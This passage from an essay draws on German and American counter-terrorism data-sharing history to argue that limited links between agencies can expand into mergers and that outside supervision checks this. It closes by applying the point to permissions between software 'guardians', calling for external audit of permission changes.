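One objection is that a limited link is only the first stage of a merger. Once the link exists, each extension looks small and useful, and a failure gives people a reason to make it.

Limited sharing can grow into something closer to a merger, and Germany provides the best evidence for this. Its constitutional court accepted a shared counter-terrorism database in 2013 because it was little more than an index. Twenty months later, the law that fixed the faults the court had found also let agencies mine the data for new connections between people. In the United States, the Markle task force wanted to search the twelve watchlists kept by nine agencies together without combining them, but the government set up the Terrorist Screening Center to consolidate them. That was not necessarily a mistake, since Mihdhar and Hazmi, two of the September 11 hijackers, had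 boarded a domestic flight while they were on one list and missing from another.

Links between agencies often grow, but some have stalled or shrunk. By 2020 German agencies had not started a single data-mining project, and that year the court struck down the part of the data-mining power that served criminal prosecutions. Congress cut off money in 2003 for a Pentagon program that aimed to search databases of everyday transactions for signs of terrorism. The State Department disconnected its cables from the military network after the WikiLeaks publications, and the Director of National Intelligence's office has lost much of its staff. These links weakened after a leak, a public outcry or a loss of political interest.

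Outside supervision seems to make a difference. The German court heard the 2020 case although nobody had used the new power, because agencies could start using it at any time without the public knowing. It also accepted that a citizen could sue without being able to find out whether the database included him. Brandon Mayfield's American case, by contrast, failed for lack of standing.

The German reasoning applies well to software, where a new permission between two guardians might take minutes to grant and leave no trace visible outside the company that runs them. An audit that covered only searches would miss the new permission, so auditors would also need to see every change to the permissions. Someone outside the company would need the right to challenge a change before anyone used it.
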